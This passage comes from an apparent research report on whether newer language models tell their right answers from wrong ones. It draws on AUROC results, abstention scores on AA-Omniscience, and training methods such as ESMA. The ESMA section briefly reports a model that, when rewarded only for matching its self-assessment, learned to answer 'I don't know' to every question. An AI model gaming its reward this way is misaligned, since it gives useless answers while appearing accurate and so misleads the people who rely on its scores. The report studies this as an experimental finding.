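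A repeat run gives an idea of how much noise to expect. Cacioli tested GLM-5, a Chinese model, again three months later with the same prompt and settings. On the 598 questions common to both runs, the two agreed on 98.5% about whether the answer was right, but AUROC went from 0.697 to 0.759. Seven of the ten steps in the table are smaller than that. (GLM-5 made fewer than 40 errors in each run, so its AUROC is noisier than most.)

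Mistakes in MMLU's answer key may also make measured discrimination too low, and they matter more as models improve. If a fifth of Opus 4.5's 79 recorded errors were actually correct answers, the formula used for misgraded τ-bench tasks would give a true AUROC of about 0.87, compared with the measured 0.80.

### Doubting old errors or no longer making them

AUROC can rise because a newer model has less confidence in the errors it still makes. It can also rise because the newer model no longer makes the confident errors that lowered the older one's score. To separate the two, Cacioli took the questions that the older model got wrong with a confidence of at least 70, and checked how the newer model did on the same questions:

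| Older and newer model | Confident errors by the older model | Share the newer model got right | Change in confidence where it was still wrong | Cacioli's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B | 321 | 82.6% | −2.7 | error removal |
| Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | 80 | 35.0% | −7.9 | better monitoring |
| Opus 4.1, Opus 4.7 | 80 | 45.0% | −6.6 | better monitoring |
| Opus 4.5, Opus 4.7 | 66 | 37.9% | +0.2 | neither |
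| DeepSeek V3.1, V3.2 | 160 | 37.5% | −2.0 | slightly better monitoring |
| DeepSeek V3.2, R1 | 135 | 47.4% | −1.8 | error removal |

Opus 4.5 fixed 28 of Opus 4.1's 80 confident errors and repeated the other 52. Average confidence on those 52 fell from 89.1 to 81.2, far more than chance would explain. Gemma 4 fixed most of Gemma 3's errors but lost little confidence in the rest, and that small drop could be noise (p = 0.052). Gemma 4 also got 32 questions wrong that Gemma 3 had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 90.8. Opus 4.7 made 31 such errors compared with Opus 4.1, but with an average confidence of 71.5.

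Confidence would probably drop somewhat even if nothing had improved, because the method picks questions on which the older model's confidence happened to be high. This effect seems small, since the same method shows no drop from Opus 4.5 to 4.7.

The labels in the last column are less certain than the numbers. Lower confidence on questions the earlier model got wrong improves discrimination only if confidence in right answers falls less. Of 80 such questions, Opus 4.5 got 28 right, but confidence on those 28 fell from 85.7 to 77.9, almost exactly as much as on the 52 it still got wrong. Opus 4.5 had apparently become better at recognising hard questions, which raises AUROC over the whole test because most errors are on hard questions. But within these 80, its average confidence was slightly lower on the answers it got right than on those it got wrong.

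Gemma 4's confidence moved in a more useful direction, rising from 94.8 to 97.2 on the questions it fixed and falling slightly on the others. Even small changes like these can affect AUROC substantially, because it depends only on the order of the confidence figures. Error removal alone can't explain the rise in AUROC from about 0.565 to 0.771, which also depended on these changes in confidence. Gemma 3 27B had a confidence of at least 70 in nearly all its wrong answers. If Gemma 4 had fixed a random four fifths of those errors and left every confidence figure unchanged, AUROC would have stayed about the same or dropped slightly.

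The DeepSeek comparison in the bottom row is not in order of release, because the R1 version in the released data is from May 2025 and is older than V3.2. In order of release, DeepSeek's AUROC went from 0.769 for R1 to 0.716 and then 0.734 for the V3 models, but R1 is a reasoning model and the V3 models may have answered without reasoning.

An operator may care more about the number of confident errors than about the mechanism. At a threshold of 70, that number fell from 80 to 66 between Opus 4.1 and 4.5. It fell from 321 to at most 91 between the two Gemma models, since Gemma 4 made only 91 errors in total.

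### Differences between subjects

Cacioli sorted the questions into six groups. Average AUROC across the 33 models was highest for applied and professional subjects such as law, medicine and accounting, at 0.750. It was 0.703 for factual recall, 0.697 for social and moral questions, 0.688 for the humanities, 0.662 for natural science and 0.655 for formal reasoning. Applied subjects came first in all 500 random resamplings of the questions. Their lead is statistically secure over every group except factual recall, but the order of the other five groups is mostly uncertain.

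Difficulty alone doesn't explain the ranking, because models were least accurate on the applied questions (82.8%) and most accurate on the humanities (92.2%). Cacioli suggests that an applied question often depends on one specific fact, which the model has either learned or not, while on a formal problem the model can take several plausible steps to a wrong result. The study didn't look inside the models to test this guess.

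Individual models can show much larger differences between subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro has an AUROC of 0.889 on applied questions and 0.485 on natural science, so one confidence threshold would work well for the first subject and be useless for the second. But the natural science figure is based on only seven errors. When Cacioli split each model's questions into random halves, the ranking of subjects in one half barely predicted the ranking in the other (a typical correlation of 0.16). To learn how well a model discriminates in chemistry, a team has to test it on chemistry questions.

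### Missing answers counted as doubt

GPT-oss-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two open-weight models, has an AUROC of 0.800 on its 518 usable answers. The first version of the Atlas reported 0.530 and presented this as a distinctive kind of failure, but 980 of the model's 1,500 replies contained no readable confidence figure, and the software had filled in a confidence of 50 for each.

Simple counting shows how the filler produced the false result. The model was right about 90% of the time whether or not it gave a figure, so filler was equally common among right and wrong answers. About 43% of right-wrong pairs then consisted of two fillers, which tie and count half. In another 12%, both figures were genuine and the right answer won 80% of the time. The remaining 45% paired a genuine figure with a filler. If genuine figures were nearly always above 50, the right answer won only when it was the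 one with the genuine figure, which was half the time. The total is

$$0.43 \times 0.5 + 0.12 \times 0.8 + 0.45 \times 0.5 = 0.54,$$

close to the published 0.530.

The corrected figure of 0.800 still warrants some caution, because the model omitted its confidence more often in some subjects than in others. Cacioli also withdrew the conclusion, based on the false figure, that the smaller GPT-oss model's better result showed that training methods matter more than size. The correction did not change the ranking of subjects.

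### How the question about confidence is put

Twenty of the 33 models also took a 524-question test in which they chose, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. The rank correlation between the models' AUROCs on that test and on MMLU was 0.00. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers on that test but had an AUROC of 0.769 on MMLU. Three Gemma 3 models produced valid signals on that test but had AUROCs between 0.498 and 0.565 on MMLU.

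The two tests used different questions, so the format may not explain all of the mismatch. Some models also made very few errors on the keep-or-withdraw test (DeepSeek-R1 made six), and noise in their scores would hide a modest correlation.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison by measuring several kinds of confidence on the same answers. It includes Gemma 4 31B, the model that improved so much on MMLU. With reasoning off, and with confidence requested separately as a number from 0 to 100, Gemma's AUROC was 0.51 on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA and 0.50 on MMLU-Pro, a harder benchmark with ten options. On MMLU-Pro, 98.6% of its valid replies were exactly 100. Its token probabilities for the same questions gave AUROCs of 0.66 and 0.80, so they contained information about correctness that its stated confidence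 didn't reflect.

Kumaran's explanation is that stated confidence may be closer to a measure of how firmly a model will stick to its answer. After the models had stated their confidence, they decided whether to give their answer to a user or withhold it. Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities showed no such gap. If the explanation is right, part of any change between generations could come from a change in how models state their confidence, with no change in the information behind it.

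For reasoning models, stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probability in four of Kumaran's seven comparisons. Such a model has often settled on an answer during its reasoning, before it writes the answer down, so the probability of the final token reflects little of its earlier uncertainty.

Discrimination also depends on when the model gives its confidence. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) compares confidence stated before solving a problem with confidence stated afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6's AUROC in mathematics was 0.500 before and 0.791 after, while the gains for factual recall were modest. This may help explain the weak results for formal reasoning on MMLU, where the prompt asked for an option and a confidence figure without any working.

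### Two small comparisons between generations

Nazzal (2026), in *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, gave five OpenAI models invented patient descriptions and asked whether each patient's decline looked more like Alzheimer's disease or the effects of depression. There were 36 descriptions with a right answer, each in three prompt formats, for 108 scored answers per model:

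| Model | Accuracy | Errors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-nano | 94.4% | 6 | 0.873 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 96.3% | 4 | 0.786 |
| gpt-5-nano | 71.3% | 31 | 0.644 |
| gpt-5 | 94.4% | 6 | 0.919 |
| gpt-5.5 | 100% | 0 | undefined |

AUROC doesn't track the models' age or accuracy, but four to six errors are too few to rank them, as with the agents on τ-bench. The errors aren't independent either. In the main run with gpt-4.1-nano, five of the seven errors came from three descriptions, all of Alzheimer-type patients who also had signs of depression. One version of the question format also lowered that model's confidence by about three points.

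Because gpt-5.5 gave no wrong answers, there are no pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, and its AUROC is undefined. This problem will become more common. The model's average confidence was 79%, so it would count as underconfident on a calibration test, but its confidence still varied with the strength of the evidence. Measuring how well such a model recognises its errors requires cases hard enough that it gets some wrong.

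Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, compares generations more directly. Six models had to match three short handwritten exam answers about happiness to their writers, a boy of 17, a woman of 28 and a man of 45. The teenager's answer was the most formal, and several models usually attributed it to one of the adults.

| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | Correlation of confidence with being right |
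|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | +0.60 | −0.27 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.65 | +0.02 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | −0.27 | +0.12 |

(The correlations also include sessions with extra context in the prompt.)

GPT-4o was overconfident, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, was not. DeepSeek V4, also from 2026, was as overconfident as GPT-4o, so newer models aren't automatically less overconfident. Lee takes the difference between the two 2026 models as a sign that developers can train models to avoid overconfidence.

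But GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence had no detectable relationship to whether a particular match was right, much like Model A's. This is still better than GPT-4o, which was more confident when it was wrong. The study used only three texts, chosen to defy stereotypes, so its hundreds of answers per model mostly repeat the same three judgements. It illustrates calibration improving without discrimination, but is poor evidence of how often that happens.

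### The newest models

Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026), in *Jev in Medicine*, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol in September 2026 on three large sets of medical questions. With reasoning on, the AUROC of its stated probabilities was 0.801 on exam questions, 0.732 on questions about research abstracts and 0.768 on difficult diagnoses. All three are within the usual range Yona and colleagues give. With reasoning off, AUROC was lower on the diagnoses (0.728) but higher on the exam questions (0.818) and the questions about abstracts (0.786).

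On the exam questions, GPT-6 Sol gave a probability of at least 0.9 to 93% of its answers, including 180 of its 237 wrong ones. However, the test deliberately included questions where the correct choice was "I don't know or cannot answer", and by the published figures, about 148 of the errors were on these questions. The AUROC on this test therefore depends heavily on how the model treats questions without an answer, and may be a poor guide to how well it recognizes ordinary medical mistakes.

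The comparison model, Jev, assigns a probability to each option directly instead of writing text. On the same exam questions, it had a better AUROC (0.845) and gave a probability of 0.9 or more to only 48 of its 346 wrong answers. But its confidence was no more useful for choosing which answers to accept. Among roughly the most confident half of each model's answers, 93.9% of Jev's and 94.2% of GPT-6 Sol's were right, because GPT-6 Sol made fewer errors overall. On the difficult diagnoses, Jev's AUROC dropped to 0.645.

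In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) tested 13 "decision models" in October and found AUROCs from 0.766 to 0.901. The most accurate model, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, assigned a probability of at least 0.9 to 77% of its answers, and 2.7% of those were wrong. For other models, the error rate at the same threshold ranged from 1.7% to 12.8%, so a threshold that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.

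The results are weaker when models judge other text. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.67 for GPT-6 Luna's confidence in its verdicts, and at most 0.73 for any model. None of these studies ran an earlier GPT model on the same questions, so they don't show whether newer models discriminate better.

### From multiple choice to open answers

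Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, while most users ask for answers in the model's own words. AUROC could be higher or lower on such open-ended questions. Lucky guesses, which lower AUROC, are common with four options but rare in open-ended answers. But a list of options includes the right answer, and seeing it may lower the model's confidence in a tempting wrong one, whereas the right answer may never come up in an open-ended question.

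Answer options can make a question much easier. In Lee's study, when the models had to estimate the teenager's age without a list, Claude Fable 5's accuracy on that text fell from 92% to 26% and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 50% to 17%. The study doesn't report how well the models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones without the list.

Kumaran provides one of the few direct comparisons between multiple-choice and open-answer questions. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence had AUROCs of 0.64, 0.68 and 0.63 on three multiple-choice benchmarks and 0.62 on Humanity's Last Exam with open answers. The drop is small at most, but the open questions were also much harder, so the effect of the format isn't clear.

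The choice of questions can affect AUROC more than the choice of model. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one method of measuring GPT-4.1's confidence has an AUROC of 0.895 on science questions from the SciQ benchmark and 0.632 on SimpleQA. That gap of 0.26 is larger than the biggest gain between model generations on MMLU, 0.21. An AUROC from an exam therefore shouldn't be used to decide which answers to open questions to accept. The gains between generations might still carry over to open questions, though GAIA, which has short open answers, showed no clear gain.

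## Do newer models decline the questions they would get wrong?

A confidence figure is useful only if someone acts on it. A model can use its own uncertainty to decide which questions to decline. If it does this well, it would have got most of the declined questions wrong.

The longest public record of whether models decline questions they would get wrong comes from AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The original version, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software. Each question has one short answer, such as a date or a name, that only an expert is likely to know. The models can't search the web, and they are told in the prompt that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

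Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question, for example, calls for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The correct answer is 24.8, while "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A reply that amounts to "I don't know" counts as not attempted, even if it mentions the right answer as a possibility.

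Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted replies. The benchmark reports three figures:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{c}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

The net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all replies that aren't correct. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had 54% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 88%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model didn't get right, so the model gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions. The source describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, which can't be right because the two figures would then add up to more than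 100%.

### The scores in December 2026

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) launched on 9 November, has the highest net score. At its maximum effort setting it has 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page with current results. So 79 − 67 = 12% of its replies are wrong. Another 9% are abstentions or partly correct answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/21, or about 57%. (Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.)

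The lowest hallucination rate on the same page is 4%, shared by two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. Argon's accuracy is only 48%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports that Carbon at high effort has 58% accuracy and an 11% hallucination rate. It also lists a net score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, which together imply an accuracy of about 65%.

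| Model and effort setting | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score | Correct share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 | 87% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 48 | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 46 | 96% |

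The current version has 3,000 questions, so these figures are much less noisy than the agent results on τ-bench. Fable 5.2's net score has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and its hallucination rate is calculated from roughly 630 replies that weren't correct.

### From 39% to 79% accuracy

When the AA-Omniscience benchmark launched in November 2025, the most accurate models, Grok 4 and GPT-5, got 39% of the questions right. Only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), noted that the most accurate models tended to guess when they lacked the answer, while Anthropic's models had the lowest hallucination rates.

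The table shows how some of the leading models scored on the original questions. Where Artificial Analysis published only two of the three scores, the third is calculated from the formulas.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Correct share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 | 54% |
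| Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 40% | 88% | 13 | 57% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 | 71% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 | 75% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 | 74% |

Most of the improvement came from more right answers. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5, the net score rose by 39 points, 29 from more right answers and 9 from fewer wrong ones (the parts don't add up to 39 because of rounding). The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* also attributed that model's lead mainly to its accuracy, and Artificial Analysis (2026) said the same of Fable 5 when that model took first place in June.

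The step from Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro is the best evidence in the table that a newer model declines questions its predecessor got wrong. Accuracy barely changed, but wrong answers fell from 40% to 22%. Gemini 3 Pro gave a right or wrong answer to about 94% of the questions, and 3.1 Pro to about 77%. If 3.1 Pro had known as much as its predecessor and had picked the extra questions to decline at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 44%, but it was 55%. Either the model declined mostly questions it would have got wrong, or it learned a lot of new facts and lost some of the benefit by declining too many questions. The first explanation is simpler, but the second is also consistent with the scores.

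The hallucination rate is a poor measure of progress on its own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 both gave wrong answers to 22% of the questions, but Fable 5 has the higher hallucination rate, 64% against 49%. This is because the rate divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model didn't get right, and that number was smaller for Fable 5. A model that learns new facts and otherwise behaves the same can easily look more prone to hallucinate.

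Claude Fable 5.1 did give more wrong answers than Fable 5, though, with 1.8 more wrong and 1.8 more right per hundred questions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 93.4% of the questions, and that its higher accuracy and higher hallucination rate cancelled out in the net score. The same results would occur if Anthropic had only lowered the confidence threshold for answering and half the extra answers were right. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that another Claude model is similarly ready to answer when unsure.

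The Fable results also include some answers from another Claude model, because Artificial Analysis ran the Fable models with a fallback to that model for questions flagged by safety filters. For Fable 5, the fallback affected about 8% of tasks across the company's main set of benchmarks.

### The new questions in October 2026

Scores from before and after October 2026 are not directly comparable, as Artificial Analysis warns in its methodology. That month, it replaced the original questions with version 1.1. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models. It also added new questions, corrected faulty ones and switched to a different grading model.

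The effect on most models seems small. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that net scores on version 1.1 are 2 points lower on average, with a median drop of 0.6. The rise from Fable 5.1's 43 to Fable 5.2's 67 is therefore mostly real, though its size of 24 points is approximate.

Removing easy questions affects accuracy more than the hallucination rate. Dropping a question that a model gets right lowers its accuracy but doesn't change its hallucination rate, which is calculated only from replies that aren't correct. New questions and a new grader are also unlikely to explain a fall in the rate as large as Google's, from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

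### When a wrong answer costs more

The net score subtracts one point for a wrong answer, so it pays to answer whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A pharmacist checking a dose would want a much stricter rule. With a penalty of $L$ points for each wrong answer, a model's score is its percentage correct minus $L$ times its percentage incorrect. The ranking of the current models depends heavily on $L$:

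| Model | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | 44 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | 13 | −91 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 46 | 42 | 29 |

Fable 5.2 is well ahead when a wrong answer costs as much as a right one gains. At a penalty of about 3 it is level with the two Gemini models, and at 9 it would do better to decline everything. (Rounding in the published scores could shift the figures for higher penalties by several points.)

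This comparison is a little unfair to the Claude models because the prompt didn't mention such penalties. Mentioning them made models abstain more in Kalai and colleagues' tests.

Jackson and colleagues suggest reducing the penalty to half a point instead. They were concerned that a model which declined every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 at launch. But with that penalty, answering raises a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right is above a third, so the change would reward more guessing. It is also less necessary now that the leading models score far above 0.

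### Caution and discrimination

A low hallucination rate can come from either caution or discrimination. Caution is how readily a model declines to answer, and discrimination here is how well its abstentions single out the questions it would have got wrong.

An earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, as having the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. A model that small can't hold many specialist facts, so it almost certainly got this rate by declining nearly every question, just as a program that always printed "I don't know" would get a rate of 0%.

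The share of attempted answers that are right doesn't measure discrimination either, because it also depends on how much the model knows. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate at launch, 26%. It answered 16% of the questions correctly and about 22% wrongly, so 42% of its attempted answers were right. GPT-5 did slightly better, at 44%, with a hallucination rate three times as high, but it answered nearly everything, so its 44% mostly reflects how much it knew. If Haiku would have got only 20% right when answering everything, then it more than doubled that share by declining questions.

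The missing number is how many of the declined questions a model would have got right. Call it $x$, per hundred questions, and count partly correct replies as declined to keep things simple, so that $a$ now includes them. The choice between answering and declining is then a confidence score with two levels, and its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{c+x} - \frac{i}{i+a-x}\right).$$

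The first fraction is the share of questions the model can get right that it answered. The second is the share of questions it would get wrong that it answered anyway. For Gemini 4 Argon, with $c = 48$, $i = 2.1$ and $a = 49.9$, the AUROC could be almost anything:

| Declined questions Argon would have got right, per 100 asked | Accuracy if it had to answer everything | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48% | 0.98 |
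| 10 | 58% | 0.89 |
| 31 | 79% | 0.75 |
| 48 | 96% | about 0.5 |

In the top row, Argon answers every question it would get right and declines nearly all the others. In the bottom row, it would get almost every question right but declines half the questions at random. Its accuracy, hallucination rate and net score would be the same in both cases.

Results from other models make the bottom row very unlikely. The most accurate model on the benchmark gets 79% right. If Argon would get no more than 79% right when forced to answer, its AUROC is at least 0.75.

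For Claude Fable 5.2, the published figures give a useful upper limit. The best case is that $x$ is zero, and the formula then reduces to

$$\text{AUROC}_{\max} = 1 - \frac{\text{hallucination rate}}{2},$$

or about 0.71 for Fable 5.2. So Argon's choice of when to answer is probably a better guide to its errors than Fable 5.2's, even though Fable 5.2 knows far more. The limit applies only to the choice between answering and declining. Fable 5.2 answers so readily that its abstentions can catch at most 9 of the 21 questions per hundred that it doesn't get right, but a numerical confidence score might separate the other 12 wrong answers from its right ones much better.

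Argon may also decline somewhat too often. Carbon at high effort answers about 12 more questions per hundred than Argon does, and about four in five of those extra answers are right. If the two models have learned roughly the same facts, Argon is declining many questions it would get right about 80% of the time, which would be too strict for most uses. But Carbon may have learned more facts, and the published scores can't show which explanation is correct.

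### Making a model answer the questions it declined

A tester could measure $x$ with a forced-answer run, which means asking the model the declined questions again, requiring its best guess, and grading the answers. On version 1.1, that would take about 1,500 questions for Argon and 270 for Fable 5.2. Argon's AUROC would be 0.89 if it got 20% of its declined questions right and 0.75 if it got 62% right. With 1,500 questions, the standard error of that percentage would be little more than one point, so the tester could easily distinguish these cases.

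A forced guess may differ from what the model would otherwise have answered, because the new instruction could change how much the model reasons about a question and because the model's answers vary somewhat from run to run. But these effects would have to be very large to account for the difference between 20% and 62%.

Jackson and colleagues' paper on AA-Omniscience contains no such run. The closest is Kalai and colleagues' comparison of GPT-5-mini's ordinary answers with its forced guesses on SimpleQA, which gave the AUROC of 0.73 mentioned earlier. In the ordinary run, the model declined about 73% of the questions it would have got wrong and 27% of those it would have got right. Its hallucination rate in that run was about 25%, which alone would allow an AUROC as high as 0.88. The model was therefore worse at telling which questions it would get wrong than its low hallucination rate might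 suggest.

Cacioli's keep-or-withdraw test provides the same information, because withdrawn answers can still be graded. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew nearly all its correct answers in that test. If it had been able to decline questions at the start, and had done so as readily as it withdrew answers, it could have had a very low hallucination rate while declining almost every question it could answer correctly. Neither experiment included Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, the models in the current results for which it matters most whether they decline too many questions in general or mainly the ones they would get wrong.

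## Can a model be trained to tell its right answers from its wrong ones?

Training can improve a model's discrimination considerably, though mostly on questions that resemble the training data. The more successful experiments have raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.17. The main obstacle is confident errors, especially those a model repeats every time it gets the same question.

The work goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), which found that language models could partly predict their own correctness. The researchers took Anthropic models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters and, without training them for the task, showed each model one of its own answers and asked whether it was true or false. When the largest model gave more than a 50% probability of "true", the answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in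 general. Models of every size judged answers from a smaller model more easily than answers from a larger one, which fits the earlier point that models have unusual difficulty spotting their own errors.

They then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Most later methods are variations on this procedure.

### How the training works

1. Collect questions with known answers.
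2. Have the model answer each question many times, with some randomness. Kadavath and colleagues drew 30 answers per question.
3. Grade the answers. If 20 of the 30 are right, the target for that question is 2/3.
4. Add a small predictor that takes the model's internal activations at the end of the question and outputs a number between 0 and 1.
5. Adjust the predictor's weights, and often the model's too, to bring the output closer to the target.
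6. Test the result on questions left out of the training.

The measure of error in step 5 has to make honesty the best policy. Squared error does. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the predictor outputs $c$, the expected squared error is

$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = (c-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is smallest when $c = p$. A predictor that can't distinguish one question from another does best to output the average success rate every time, like Model A. It can do better only if the activations contain information about which questions the model will get right.

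Kadavath and colleagues found that they do. The table shows the AUROC of their largest model after training on trivia alone and after training on four kinds of task:

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on trivia, arithmetic, word prediction and Python |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Predicting a passage's last word | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
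| School maths problems (in neither training set) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

(These figures compare questions that the model usually gets right with questions that it usually gets wrong, so they tend to be higher than an AUROC for single answers.)

Training on trivia helped the predictor a lot on arithmetic but much less on the other three tasks, and its confidence figures were often badly calibrated on new tasks. The predictor may also have learned mainly which questions are hard for any model. When Kadavath and colleagues compared two equally capable models with different training data, each was only somewhat better at predicting its own results than the other's. An operator who only wants to find errors needn't care whether the predictor has learned which questions are hard in general or which ones its own model gets wrong.

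### Why recalibration is no substitute

Recalibration takes much less compute than training, but it can't make a model better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Applying one strictly increasing function to every confidence figure, as with the halved version of Model B, preserves the order of the answers and therefore AUROC. If the function is flat in places, it creates ties, which usually lower AUROC.

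New information can change the order. Suppose that 50 of Model A's answers are about law, 49 of them right, and the other 50 are about physics, 41 of them right. The model gives 90% confidence to all of them, so any single function must give them all the same new figure. But an engineer who knows the subject can relabel the law answers 98% and the physics answers 82%. The right answer now wins in 49 × 9 = 441 of the 900 pairs, and 418 pairs are still ties, so AUROC rises from 0.5 to

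$$\frac{441 + 209}{900} = 0.72.$$

*Know When You're Wrong* computes a confidence score from probabilities the model has already produced. It divides the probability of the model's chosen answer by the total probability of all the permitted answers, such as "Yes" and "No". For Gemma-3-4B, this raised the average AUROC over seven tasks from 0.54 to 0.75. For GLM-4-9B, it made almost no difference, presumably because that model usually assigned little probability to anything other than the permitted answers.

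### Repeated answers and internal states

Other methods look for new information without training on graded answers. One of the best-known sampling-based methods, semantic entropy, measures disagreement among repeated answers as

$$-\sum_m q_m \log q_m,$$

where $q_m$ is the share of answers with meaning $m$. The result is 0 if all the answers agree, and it grows as they spread over more meanings. Kadavath and colleagues tried something similar by showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them. This helped on questions with short answers, but less on code and worked maths solutions.

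*Circe* (2026) describes two internal-state methods, which use the model's activations. EigenScore measures how similar the activations are across several responses, so it is another measure of agreement. CoE measures how far and at what angle the activations move within a single response.

Agreement among a model's repeated answers helps detect errors the model makes only some of the time, but is a poor guide to errors it makes consistently. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, existing detectors reached an AUROC of up to about 0.90 on inconsistent errors. On self-consistent errors, semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning, did no better than guessing and sometimes did worse. Probes trained on activations did better than semantic entropy on these errors but still much worse than on inconsistent ones, and their performance dropped further when they were tested on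 a different dataset from the one used in training.

The mix of errors therefore limits the overall figure. AUROC is an average over a model's wrong answers, each compared with all its right ones. If a detector scores 0.9 on occasional errors and 0.5 on self-consistent ones, and a third of all errors are self-consistent, its overall AUROC is

$$\tfrac{2}{3} \times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{3} \times 0.5 = 0.77.$$

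### What training achieved in 2026

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, trained small open models on trivia. Each model answered every question and, in a separate session, replied yes or no when asked whether it knew the answer. The training method, ESMA, is an evolution strategy. It adds random noise to the model's weights to create many variants, scores each on both tasks, shifts the weights towards the variants that did best, and repeats.

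In one variant, the model earns one point for a right answer and another if its yes or no about whether it knows the answer matches the result. The point for right answers is necessary because when Park and colleagues rewarded only the match, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to every trivia question and "no" to whether it knew the answer. Its yes-or-no responses always matched the results, but its answers were useless. With both points available, a model that says "no" earns one point whether its answer is right or wrong, so it gains nothing by failing on purpose.

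They also tried calibration fine-tuning, an existing method that trains confidence to match success rates. The table shows both results for the Qwen2.5 models:

| Model size | AUROC before | After calibration fine-tuning | After ESMA | Calibration error before and after calibration fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.672 | 0.699 | 0.751 | 80%, 8% |
| 3 billion | 0.601 | 0.640 | 0.755 | 73%, 2% |
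| 7 billion | 0.676 | 0.709 | 0.747 | 61%, 4% |

Calibration fine-tuning removed at least 90% of the calibration error but raised AUROC by only 0.03 to 0.04. ESMA raised AUROC by 0.07 to 0.15.

The published rates also show what changed in the 3-billion model's replies. Before ESMA, it claimed to know the answer to 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. Afterwards, the figures were 71% and 31%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which did not have this training, claimed to know 84% of the questions it got right and 53% of those it got wrong. (The 3-billion model's accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%, so part of its improvement may come from a change in which questions it got wrong.)

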